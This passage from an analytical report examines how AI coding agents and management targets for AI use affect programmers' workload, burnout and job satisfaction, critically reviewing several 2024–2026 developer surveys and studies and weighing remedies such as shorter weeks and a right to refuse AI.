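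Amazon's managers had reason to expect that engineers would exaggerate how much AI they used. The company's own guidance mentions Goodhart's law, which Roytburg gives as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts that people will move their effort to whatever their employer counts. Roy's machinists also left their managers with misleading numbers, in their case by hiding how much they could produce.

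Companies still had a reason to try such targets. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Someone who has never used an agent can't know whether it would help, and a month of compulsory use might teach them. That justifies a short trial but not a permanent ranking. The ranking is also worse for Daniel than an output target, because he could meet a modest output target by hand but can't meet an AI-use target without using AI, however good his code is.

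### Using AI to satisfy managers

A survey from autumn 2026 suggests that many developers feel this kind of pressure. Adaptavist, a company that sells software and consulting to development teams, surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. The fullest figures are in Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*:

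- 52% used AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations;
- 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work;
- 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance;
- 60% said that expectations about AI meant they had to do more with fewer resources;
- 37% worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use AI.

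The technology site TechRadar summed up the survey with the line "Developers are using AI to keep managers happy" above Hale's (2026) report, *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*. Sugue's own article opens with the claim that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. The 52% figure doesn't support that claim. Someone who finds AI useful for nine tasks a week and uses it for one more to please the boss would agree that they use it more than necessary, even though pleasing the boss isn't their main reason for using it.

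In the same survey, 40% of developers, and 52% of women, said AI was making software development less enjoyable. Sugue doesn't report whether these were mostly people whose managers pressed them to use AI, and makes that kind of comparison only for anxiety. Among developers who said their employer forced AI on them, 61% felt more anxious about their careers, compared with 54% of all respondents. The gap is small, so most of the anxiety probably has other causes, such as fear that AI will replace them. Adaptavist has something to gain from the conclusion that companies should invest in better conditions for developers.

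### Working more without an order

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees, none of whom had to use AI. Harvard Business Review published their early results, from eight months at the company, in February 2026 as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. Ye watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and others.

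In an interview with Laura Counts, a writer at the school, Ye described three kinds of work intensification. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in their day disappeared. They also worked on several things at once, running agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

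Nobody had told the workers to do any of this, and many found it exciting at first. Ye thinks the pressure came later, once others began to treat the extra effort as normal and people had to do still more to stand out. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that people felt an unspoken pressure when they saw how much their colleagues were getting done. One worker had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

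Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum when they described a session of prompting, but about feeling busy and stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A researcher could therefore miss the strain by asking only about the last hour, or the pleasure by asking only about the past month.

Ranganathan and Ye studied one company and had no similar company without AI to compare it with, so the company may simply have become busier that year. But people with no employer describe the same thing. Willison (2026), who works for himself, often has two or three projects running in parallel, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He also knows people who are losing sleep because they can't resist building one more feature. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, contrasts Willison with a junior engineer in San Francisco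 who felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing his manager's instructions to the agent. Unlike Willison, the engineer probably can't stop when he is tired.

### Are programmers working longer hours?

If agents lead people to work in the evenings, company records should show it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a late 2025 report by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track how their engineers work. Among more than 500 developers, teams approved and added an average of 27.2% more code changes to their products, and people submitted 19.6% more code outside their ordinary hours.

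The two percentages don't show whether people worked longer, because neither measures hours. Suppose a programmer used to submit 100 pieces of code a month, ten of them in the evening. If an agent helps her submit 27% more at all times of day, she will submit almost 13 in the evening without working any later. If her evening submissions rose by only 19.6%, she would submit about 12, a slightly smaller share of her work than before. Interviews provide better evidence. According to Multitudes' founder Lauren Peate, people said they felt more pressure to get work done and seemed to be working more hours because of it. Her company doesn't claim to have proved that AI was the cause.

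Other surveys have mixed results. In a yearly survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% between 2025 and 2026 (InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026)). This drop is surprising because the tools improved greatly in that year. Rising targets could explain it. Once a programmer has to finish eight features a week, she stops comparing her week with the ones in which she finished four, and no longer notices the time she saves. But Atlassian may also have surveyed different people in the two years, or people may have become better at estimating their savings. The programmers in the survey by Mali and colleagues reported rushing to meet deadlines about as often with AI as without it, which is some evidence against a general speed-up.

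### A model of burnout

Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, tried to connect AI, workload and burnout in a single statistical model. They invited people from 56 open-source communities and some professional groups to take a survey, and used 442 responses. The model follows a standard theory that people burn out when the demands of a job outweigh its resources. It treats workload and pressure to use AI as demands, and autonomy and the time and training to learn AI as resources. To measure burnout, they asked respondents to rate four statements on topics such as exhaustion, interest in their work and job security.

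Burnout was higher among developers who reported heavier demands (a standardized coefficient of 0.40) and lower among those with more resources (−0.36) or a positive view of AI (−0.25). For two developers with the same resources and opinion of AI, the model predicts burnout 0.4 standard deviations higher for the one whose demands are one standard deviation higher. Together the three factors accounted for about 40% of the differences in burnout. Workload mattered more than pressure to use AI, and autonomy mattered more than training.

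Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI increases burnout by increasing demands. Their model doesn't show this, because it has no measure of whether or how much people use AI. The workload questions don't mention AI either. One asks whether people often have to do more work than they can do well, which could have been true before coding agents existed. One of the four burnout statements is also about whether the person's workload is manageable, so workload and burnout would be related even if overwork exhausted nobody. People who are already exhausted may also judge their workload more harshly.

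In the same study, developers at larger organisations reported much more pressure to use AI than those at small ones, but practically the same workload. If pressure to use AI usually led to overwork, their workload should have been heavier too, unless something else about larger organisations offsets the effect.

In their written comments, developers linked AI to the pace more directly. One compared AI to a fuel additive that makes a car built for 65 miles an hour cruise at 100, and felt that their brain was now doing the same. Another wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Developers who could decide when to use AI and whose deadlines hadn't changed were more relaxed about it. These comments fit the idea that Daniel's problem is largely the target, but about half the respondents left no comment, and those who did may have felt more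 strongly.

### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want the extra features. Like Daniel, a company can't slow down alone. If its rivals use agents to cut their prices while it lets its staff keep the saved time, it will lose business and eventually jobs.

Customers also gain from faster work. They may get a repair in days instead of weeks, or a useful product that was previously too expensive to build. Amazon says staff without technical training can now build some of their own tools, which lets its technical teams deliver more for customers. Morris would have asked whether customers needed all the extra output. But a programmer who wants to spend 12 paid hours a week on code that nobody will use has to explain why customers should pay for that time.

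Many programmers like the faster pace. In an earlier Adaptavist survey of 240 developers in the US and UK, 74% said they were building more with AI-assisted coding and 71% said it made them better at their job (Lagonsin (2026), in *AI vibe coding boosts output but strains oversight*). Ruth's score rises from 6.0 to 7.0 when she finishes eight features, and she would lose that gain if a rule limited the whole team to four.

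This case supports producing more of what customers want, but companies don't always measure that, and wasted tokens don't help customers. Chen and Stratton found that firms' software output rose less than coding speed because reviews held it up. DORA has found that teams that use more AI have to withdraw or repair changes after release more often. A company that doubles its feature target may therefore record twice as many features but get rather less than twice the benefit.

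Pressure to work faster can also weaken programmers' skills. Scientific American describes an experiment by Anthropic in which engineers did a task using a software library that was new to them. Those with AI were not reliably faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library. The engineers who asked the AI questions, and didn't just have it write the code, generally did better. People under pressure to finish quickly are more likely to take the code without asking questions.

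### Remedies

Amazon has tried the easiest remedy, closing the rankings. That saves money and removes a reason to use AI pointlessly. But it would do little for Smith, who keeps up with her colleagues' output rather than their token counts.

Ye proposes what she and Ranganathan call an "AI practice", which includes short pauses before big decisions, hours without interruptions, and time to talk to colleagues. They have not tested it, but it might make the day less exhausting. If a team still has to deliver eight features by Friday, though, people will have to make up the time at lunch or in the evening.

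Letting workers choose what to delegate has more evidence behind it. Autonomy was the more important of the two resources in the study by Feng and colleagues, and developers in Stack Overflow research ranked autonomy and trust to manage their own tasks as their greatest need, ahead of pay. The US screenwriters' union won a right of this kind in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Its contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, and bars the studio from requiring it.

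A right to refuse works well for screenwriters because studios usually buy individual scripts rather than set a weekly quota. Programmers would also need a lower target. In the invented week, writing eight features by hand would take 48 hours, and the 16 hours of other work would make it a 64-hour week.

Companies could instead set aside part of the saved time. Google was long known for letting engineers spend a fifth of their working week on their own projects. For Daniel, that would be eight hours a week of writing code by hand. But Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive, later said it was really "120% time", because people did their own projects on top of a full week's work. Set-aside hours last only if the company lowers its other demands.

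A shorter week is easier to protect, since everyone can see whether the office is closed on Friday. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), Fan, Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, while neither changed much at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. The organisations volunteered, so they may have been unusually well run or keen for the trial to succeed. The time off also didn't come from work that AI had sped up.

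In the invented week, a feature takes three hours with the agent, so five features and the 16 hours of other work take 31 hours. The company could close on Fridays and still get five features a week, up from four. Daniel's hours at work would be no more enjoyable than in the week with doubled output, because he would still spend most of his programming time checking. But he would have a free day to write code, and Ruth could spend hers however she liked. The company would give up three of the four possible extra features, which it could sustain only if at least some of its rivals also gave up extra output.

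Workers could also bargain over the target itself. Together they can do what Daniel can't do alone, as Roy's machinists did without telling their managers. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council, where there is one, before introducing software that can monitor how staff perform. That gives employees more say over rankings of AI use than over how many features a team should deliver. A fair target is also hard to define, because one feature may take an hour and another a month. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), a survey of more than 24,000 developers, 66% doubted or weren't sure that their company's measurements reflected their real contributions. A team might do better to bargain over hours, staffing, or a period after a new tool arrives in which nobody may raise the target.

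Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and has barred them from punishing anyone for missing a quota that leaves no time for legally required breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two sites. Amazon disputed this, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged workers over a long period against everyone else at the site. If a company measures its programmers in the same way, there is no fixed target for a union or a government to limit, and each programmer has to keep up with whoever uses the AI agent most.

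## Programmers' job satisfaction up to late 2026

If agents and higher targets are making many programmers as miserable as Daniel, surveys that repeat a question every year should show it. Stack Overflow has sorted programmers into the same three groups by job satisfaction since 2024, and other surveys have asked about burnout, motivation and fear of layoffs. Several of these surveys found people gloomier in 2026 than in 2025, but it is much harder to say how much of the change came from AI.

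### Stack Overflow's surveys from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Stack Overflow asked professional developers, "How satisfied are you in your current professional developer role?" They answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and only a 9 or a 10 counted as happy, according to Pearson's *65,000 developers say workflow friction is crushing job satisfaction*. Erin Yepis, the Stack Overflow analyst whom Pearson interviewed, said "if you're not a hell yes, you're a no." The scale imitates the Net Promoter Score, which measures how likely customers are to recommend a company. That score usually puts 7 and 8 in a middle group, which Stack Overflow calls "complacent", so a developer who rates a job 8 probably counts as complacent.

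The figures below come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), and from the results that Stack Overflow (2026) published in October. The last column gives the share of each year's respondents who viewed AI tools favourably.

| Year | Happy at work | Complacent | Not happy | Number answering | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20.2% | 47.7% | 32.1% | 29,126 | 72% |
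| 2025 | 24.5% | 47.1% | 28.4% | part of 49,000+ | 60% |
| 2026 | 22.2% | 45.1% | 32.6% | 18,876 | 62% |

For 2025, the overview of results gives only the total number of people who took the survey. Many of them will have skipped the question about their job, as about two in five did in 2026.

In 2026, programmers' job satisfaction returned to roughly its 2024 level. Unhappy programmers outnumbered happy ones by 11.9 percentage points in 2024, 3.9 in 2025 and 10.4 in 2026. The unhappy share was half a point higher in 2026 than in 2024, which could be chance even if both samples were random, and the happy share was two points higher. Stack Overflow's summary, that there are fewer happy people and more unhappy ones, is right only in comparison with 2025. Three years of data can't show whether 2025 was unusually good or 2026 was the start of a decline.

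The low share of happy programmers in all three years reflects the strict scale as much as it reflects programming. An earlier Stack Overflow poll of 350 people found 70% happy with their current roles, according to TechRepublic's *What developers value most about their positions*. The company can also present the same result in different ways. On a page for business customers, Stack Overflow wrote that developer morale "is slipping", citing the 25% who were happy in their current role, although that share had just risen from 20%. It sells those customers software for sharing knowledge within a company.

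The 2024 survey also asked people to divide 100 points among nine parts of the job according to how much each contributed to their satisfaction. Improving the quality of code and of developers' working environments came first with 21 points, followed by learning new technology with 19. This ranking may overstate how much programmers care about craft compared with other parts of the job, because the list left out solving a problem and seeing customers use the product, the parts Ruth and Daniel like best.

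### Favouring AI without being happy at work

In 2026, 62% of respondents viewed AI favourably, while only 22% were happy at work.

If the same people had answered both questions, at least 40% of them (62 minus 22) would favour AI without being happy at work, though many of these would be "complacent". The 33% who were not happy could all be among the 38% who did not favour AI, so these percentages can't show whether programmers who dislike AI are the ones who dislike their jobs. Researchers could check this using the anonymised individual answers that Stack Overflow publishes.

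The two shares have also moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, the share favouring AI fell by 12 points while the share happy with their jobs rose by four. The next year, AI became slightly more popular and job happiness fell. The recent rise in AI's popularity may not be real, because the milder of the two positive answers changed from "favorable" in 2025 to "somewhat favorable" in 2026, which is easier to agree with.

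People who use AI every day like it more than people who use it less often. In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed it favourably, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Yepis saw a similar pattern the year before and suggested that people learn what to expect from the tools as they use them (Software Engineering Daily, 2025). But people who dislike AI will also avoid using it daily if their employer lets them.

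### Burnout among tech workers

A survey by Noam Segal, a researcher, and Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about developing products, found a steeper decline. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports that 55.7% of tech workers were at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year earlier. The share who were optimistic about their careers fell from 54.8% to 48.7%.

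*How tech workers really feel about work right now* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2025) describes the first survey, which drew more than 8,200 of the newsletter's readers. In 2026, 5,920 people took part, and the analysis covers the 5,332 who had jobs. Of these, 46.9% were product managers, who decide what a product should do and seldom write its code. Only 12.6%, or about 670 people, were engineers. In 2025, engineers and founders reported much less burnout than everyone else, so the overall burnout figure may overstate how burned out programmers are.

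Despite the burnout, 42.6% said they enjoyed their work very much or extremely, and only about a fifth enjoyed it slightly or not at all. Segal and Rachitsky explain that people enjoy the work itself but are burned out by the pace. That fits Ye's finding that people could be excited by a session of prompting and still feel stretched by their work overall. AI can now build a product manager's idea in an afternoon, and one respondent wrote, "Product has become fun again!" But the respondents were largely product managers. Most of them have gained what Ruth gained and never had a job like Daniel's to lose, so the survey can't show whether programmers still enjoy programming.

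Segal and Rachitsky also asked how working with AI had changed the way people saw themselves as professionals:

- 49.0% felt amplified, meaning that they could do more, and do it better;
- 27.4% said their role was changing in a way that was neither clearly good nor clearly bad;
- 13.9% felt destabilised, or less sure where they stood and what was really theirs;
- 5.0% felt diminished, or less essential or valuable;
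- 3.2% saw no change.

The answers don't support their conclusion that the workforce is splitting into two halves, one amplified by AI and one shaken by it. Only 18.9% chose either of the negative descriptions, and more than a quarter chose an explicitly neutral one. The first option also combined two claims that respondents sometimes wanted to separate. One wrote, "I can do more, faster, but not better."

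People who felt amplified by AI were about 1.55 standard deviations more optimistic about their careers than people who felt diminished, which is a very large gap. But this comparison is between half the sample and about 270 people at the other extreme, and people who are already confident about the future will more readily say that AI has made them better. People's ratings of their manager's effectiveness predicted burnout better than their feelings about AI did. Worse managers probably don't explain the rise in burnout, though, because the share of people who rated their manager as ineffective fell from 42.3% to 36.5%.

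### More work for the same pay

When the same survey asked how people feared AI might affect their careers, 51% chose having to do more for the same pay, 46% chose getting trapped at an unsustainable pace, and 41% chose a decline in the quality of their work. Only 22% chose losing their job to AI. These answers match the pressure Rach Smith described, but they are fears and don't show whether employers have raised targets.

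One respondent described a benefit of drudgery that is easy to miss: "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks." The respondent thought nobody could realistically work eight hours a day if AI left only creative or strategic tasks. This resembles the idea of the developer who wondered whether agents were tiring because the next hard part begins at once. For Daniel, a dull hour of updating configuration files may have been a break as well as a chore.

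Segal and Rachitsky grouped respondents by the emotions they reported about AI. Everyone in the most negative group, about 12% of the sample, resented pressure to use it, and this group was the least likely to think AI helped them. But 77% of all respondents reported at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI.

Although the figure for losing a job to AI was low, 41.2% of respondents were at least moderately worried about being laid off for any reason within a year. That worry had almost no relation to whether AI was taking over parts of their work (a correlation of 0.05). Respondents seem to blame something else for layoffs, though employees often don't know why their company is cutting jobs.

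Rachitsky has commercial interests in technology. The newsletter offers free subscriptions to many AI products to readers who buy its most expensive plan, and Lenny's Podcast's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Rachitsky may invest in companies it discusses. These interests are a reason for caution about the finding that 82% say AI makes them better at their job. The newsletter describes this as AI making them "measurably more productive", but it measured only their opinion. The interests are less obviously a reason to doubt the burnout figures, which do not promote AI.

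### Motivation and strain in other surveys

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), which covers software developers more directly, surveyed 5,463 people between July and September 2026. Of the 4,484 who answered a question about which of several problems they had recently experienced, 66% reported less motivation or interest in their work, 60% reported growing cynicism, and 57% felt emotionally drained at the end of the day. Half had trouble focusing on tasks they used to enjoy.

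Those percentages may be too high. The results list no option for people who had none of the problems, so contented developers may have skipped the question. If all 979 people who left it blank had none of the problems, the share with less motivation would be 54% instead of 66%. The survey had never asked this before, so it can't show whether developers were more motivated a year earlier.

Its question about burnout does have an earlier figure for comparison. Both times, 62% said they had experienced burnout at some point in their careers. But this measure would hardly move even if burnout rose sharply, because a programmer who burned out in 2012 is counted every year, and burning out again in 2026 doesn't change the figure. The unchanged result therefore doesn't contradict the rise in current burnout that Segal and Rachitsky found.

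Opinions of AI were also more negative in State of Devs than in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey. About half of State of Devs respondents had a positive opinion of AI and about four in ten a negative one, whereas only 21.5% of Stack Overflow's respondents were unfavourable. The difference may come partly from the questions. Stack Overflow asks about AI tools at work, while State of Devs asked for people's overall opinion of AI, and someone can like using a coding agent but still think AI is bad for the world.

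Atlassian's 2026 survey is less directly about job satisfaction. Only 28% of respondents reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ, and engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. Less friction could make people's jobs more pleasant, or just let them finish more work they dislike. Atlassian sells software meant to make teams' work run smoothly, so it benefits if customers believe AI alone isn't enough to do that.

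Academic research offers little to check these surveys against. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) point out in *At What Cost* that most studies of AI-assisted programming look at speed and code quality, and few measure burnout, stress or work-life balance. Their position paper has no new data. They argue that checking AI output is tiring work that employers don't count, and that developers have to keep delivering with familiar tools while learning new ones. They suggest that too much familiar work may bore people and too much learning may make them anxious. They work at universities and have no product to sell, but they rely on METR's finding of a 19% slowdown, which was measured with tools from early 2025. Their most useful proposal is to measure job satisfaction and burnout separately, with established questionnaires, alongside job demands and the support people get.

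### Other explanations for the decline

The timing only weakly supports the idea that AI made programmers less happy. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and happiness at work rose too. Use of agents then rose from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026, and happiness fell. Perhaps programmers liked coding assistants but not agents, as Daniel would expect. But anything else that got worse between the two surveys could explain the fall equally well.

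Layoffs may have lowered programmers' job satisfaction. Nearly one in ten respondents to State of Devs had lost a job through a layoff in the previous nine months, and over a quarter expected to have to change careers within five years. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, no measure had a stronger link with pessimism about one's career than worry about layoffs (a correlation of −0.47). Layoffs can also make satisfaction look better than it is, because people who have lost their jobs are no longer counted. If a company lays off its unhappiest programmers, its average satisfaction rises even if nobody who remains is any happier.

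Pay matters as well. Stack Overflow (2024) found that developers in many roles had taken a pay cut that year. A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that median pay had risen by 5% to 29% in 20 roles, and the company thought this probably explained why more developers were happy. Yepis told Pearson that most happy developers earn more than the median. However, satisfaction hardly changed with salary among Dutch developers, while it was more sensitive to pay in Brazil and France.

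A further difficulty is that different people answer each year. In 2025, 29% of developers in the United States were happy at work, compared with 19% in Germany. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in those two countries, and nobody in either country feels any differently from one year to the next:

- In the first year, 600 Americans and 400 Germans answer. The survey counts 174 happy Americans and 76 happy Germans, or 25% of the total.
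- In the second year, 400 Americans and 600 Germans answer. It counts 116 happy Americans and 114 happy Germans, or 23%.

The average has fallen by two points even though nobody has become less happy. Stack Overflow's real figure fell by slightly more between 2025 and 2026. The mix of countries is unlikely to shift this much in a single year, but smaller changes in respondents' age, pay and seniority can add up. In the 2024 survey, for example, 25.9% of people managers were happy at work, compared with 19.3% of developers who managed nobody.

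Stack Overflow's sample has changed. The share of respondents aged 35 or over rose from 31% in 2022 to 39% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers want more, more, more* (2024). Participation then dropped from more than 49,000 people in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. The company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Many programmers now ask a chatbot simple questions instead of using the site. AI may therefore have changed the survey's results by changing who sees the invitation, apart from any effect on people's jobs.

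The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. The share of respondents who worked alone, as freelancers or sole proprietors, rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in 2026. If they are happier than employees, as the self-employed were in Segal and Rachitsky's survey, their increased share may have hidden part of a larger fall in satisfaction among employees. But on another question, about the same share of respondents as before called themselves freelance, contract or self-employed, so some of the increase may come from how people described their workplace. The 2026 survey also dropped the question about whether respondents were developers by profession, which makes it harder to compare the same kind of worker across years.

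Segal and Rachitsky have a similar problem. They sensibly compared only questions whose wording had stayed the same, but in 2026 they did not collect respondents' age, length of experience or country, so they can't check whether the two samples differed in those ways. The second sample also had about 2,300 fewer people. A change in the sample would have to be substantial to explain all of the 11-point rise in burnout, though it could easily explain a few points.

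Trends in users' opinions of AI can also mislead when the mix of users changes. Sean Falconer, who interviewed Yepis for Software Engineering Daily, suggested that the first users were enthusiasts and that employers later made everyone else use the same tools. Average opinion among users would then fall even if every enthusiast still liked AI. Comparing users with non-users in a single year has a similar problem, because happier or more confident people may take up AI sooner, as they may have done in DORA's surveys.

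Having control over their work could make people both happier and more enthusiastic about AI. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, founders were the happiest group and the most excited about AI. People at small companies were less burned out and thought AI helped them more, and Segal and Rachitsky suggest that they have more freedom to use it. A founder can also stop using the agent for an afternoon and write the interesting part by hand, which a programmer with eight features due by Friday can't do.
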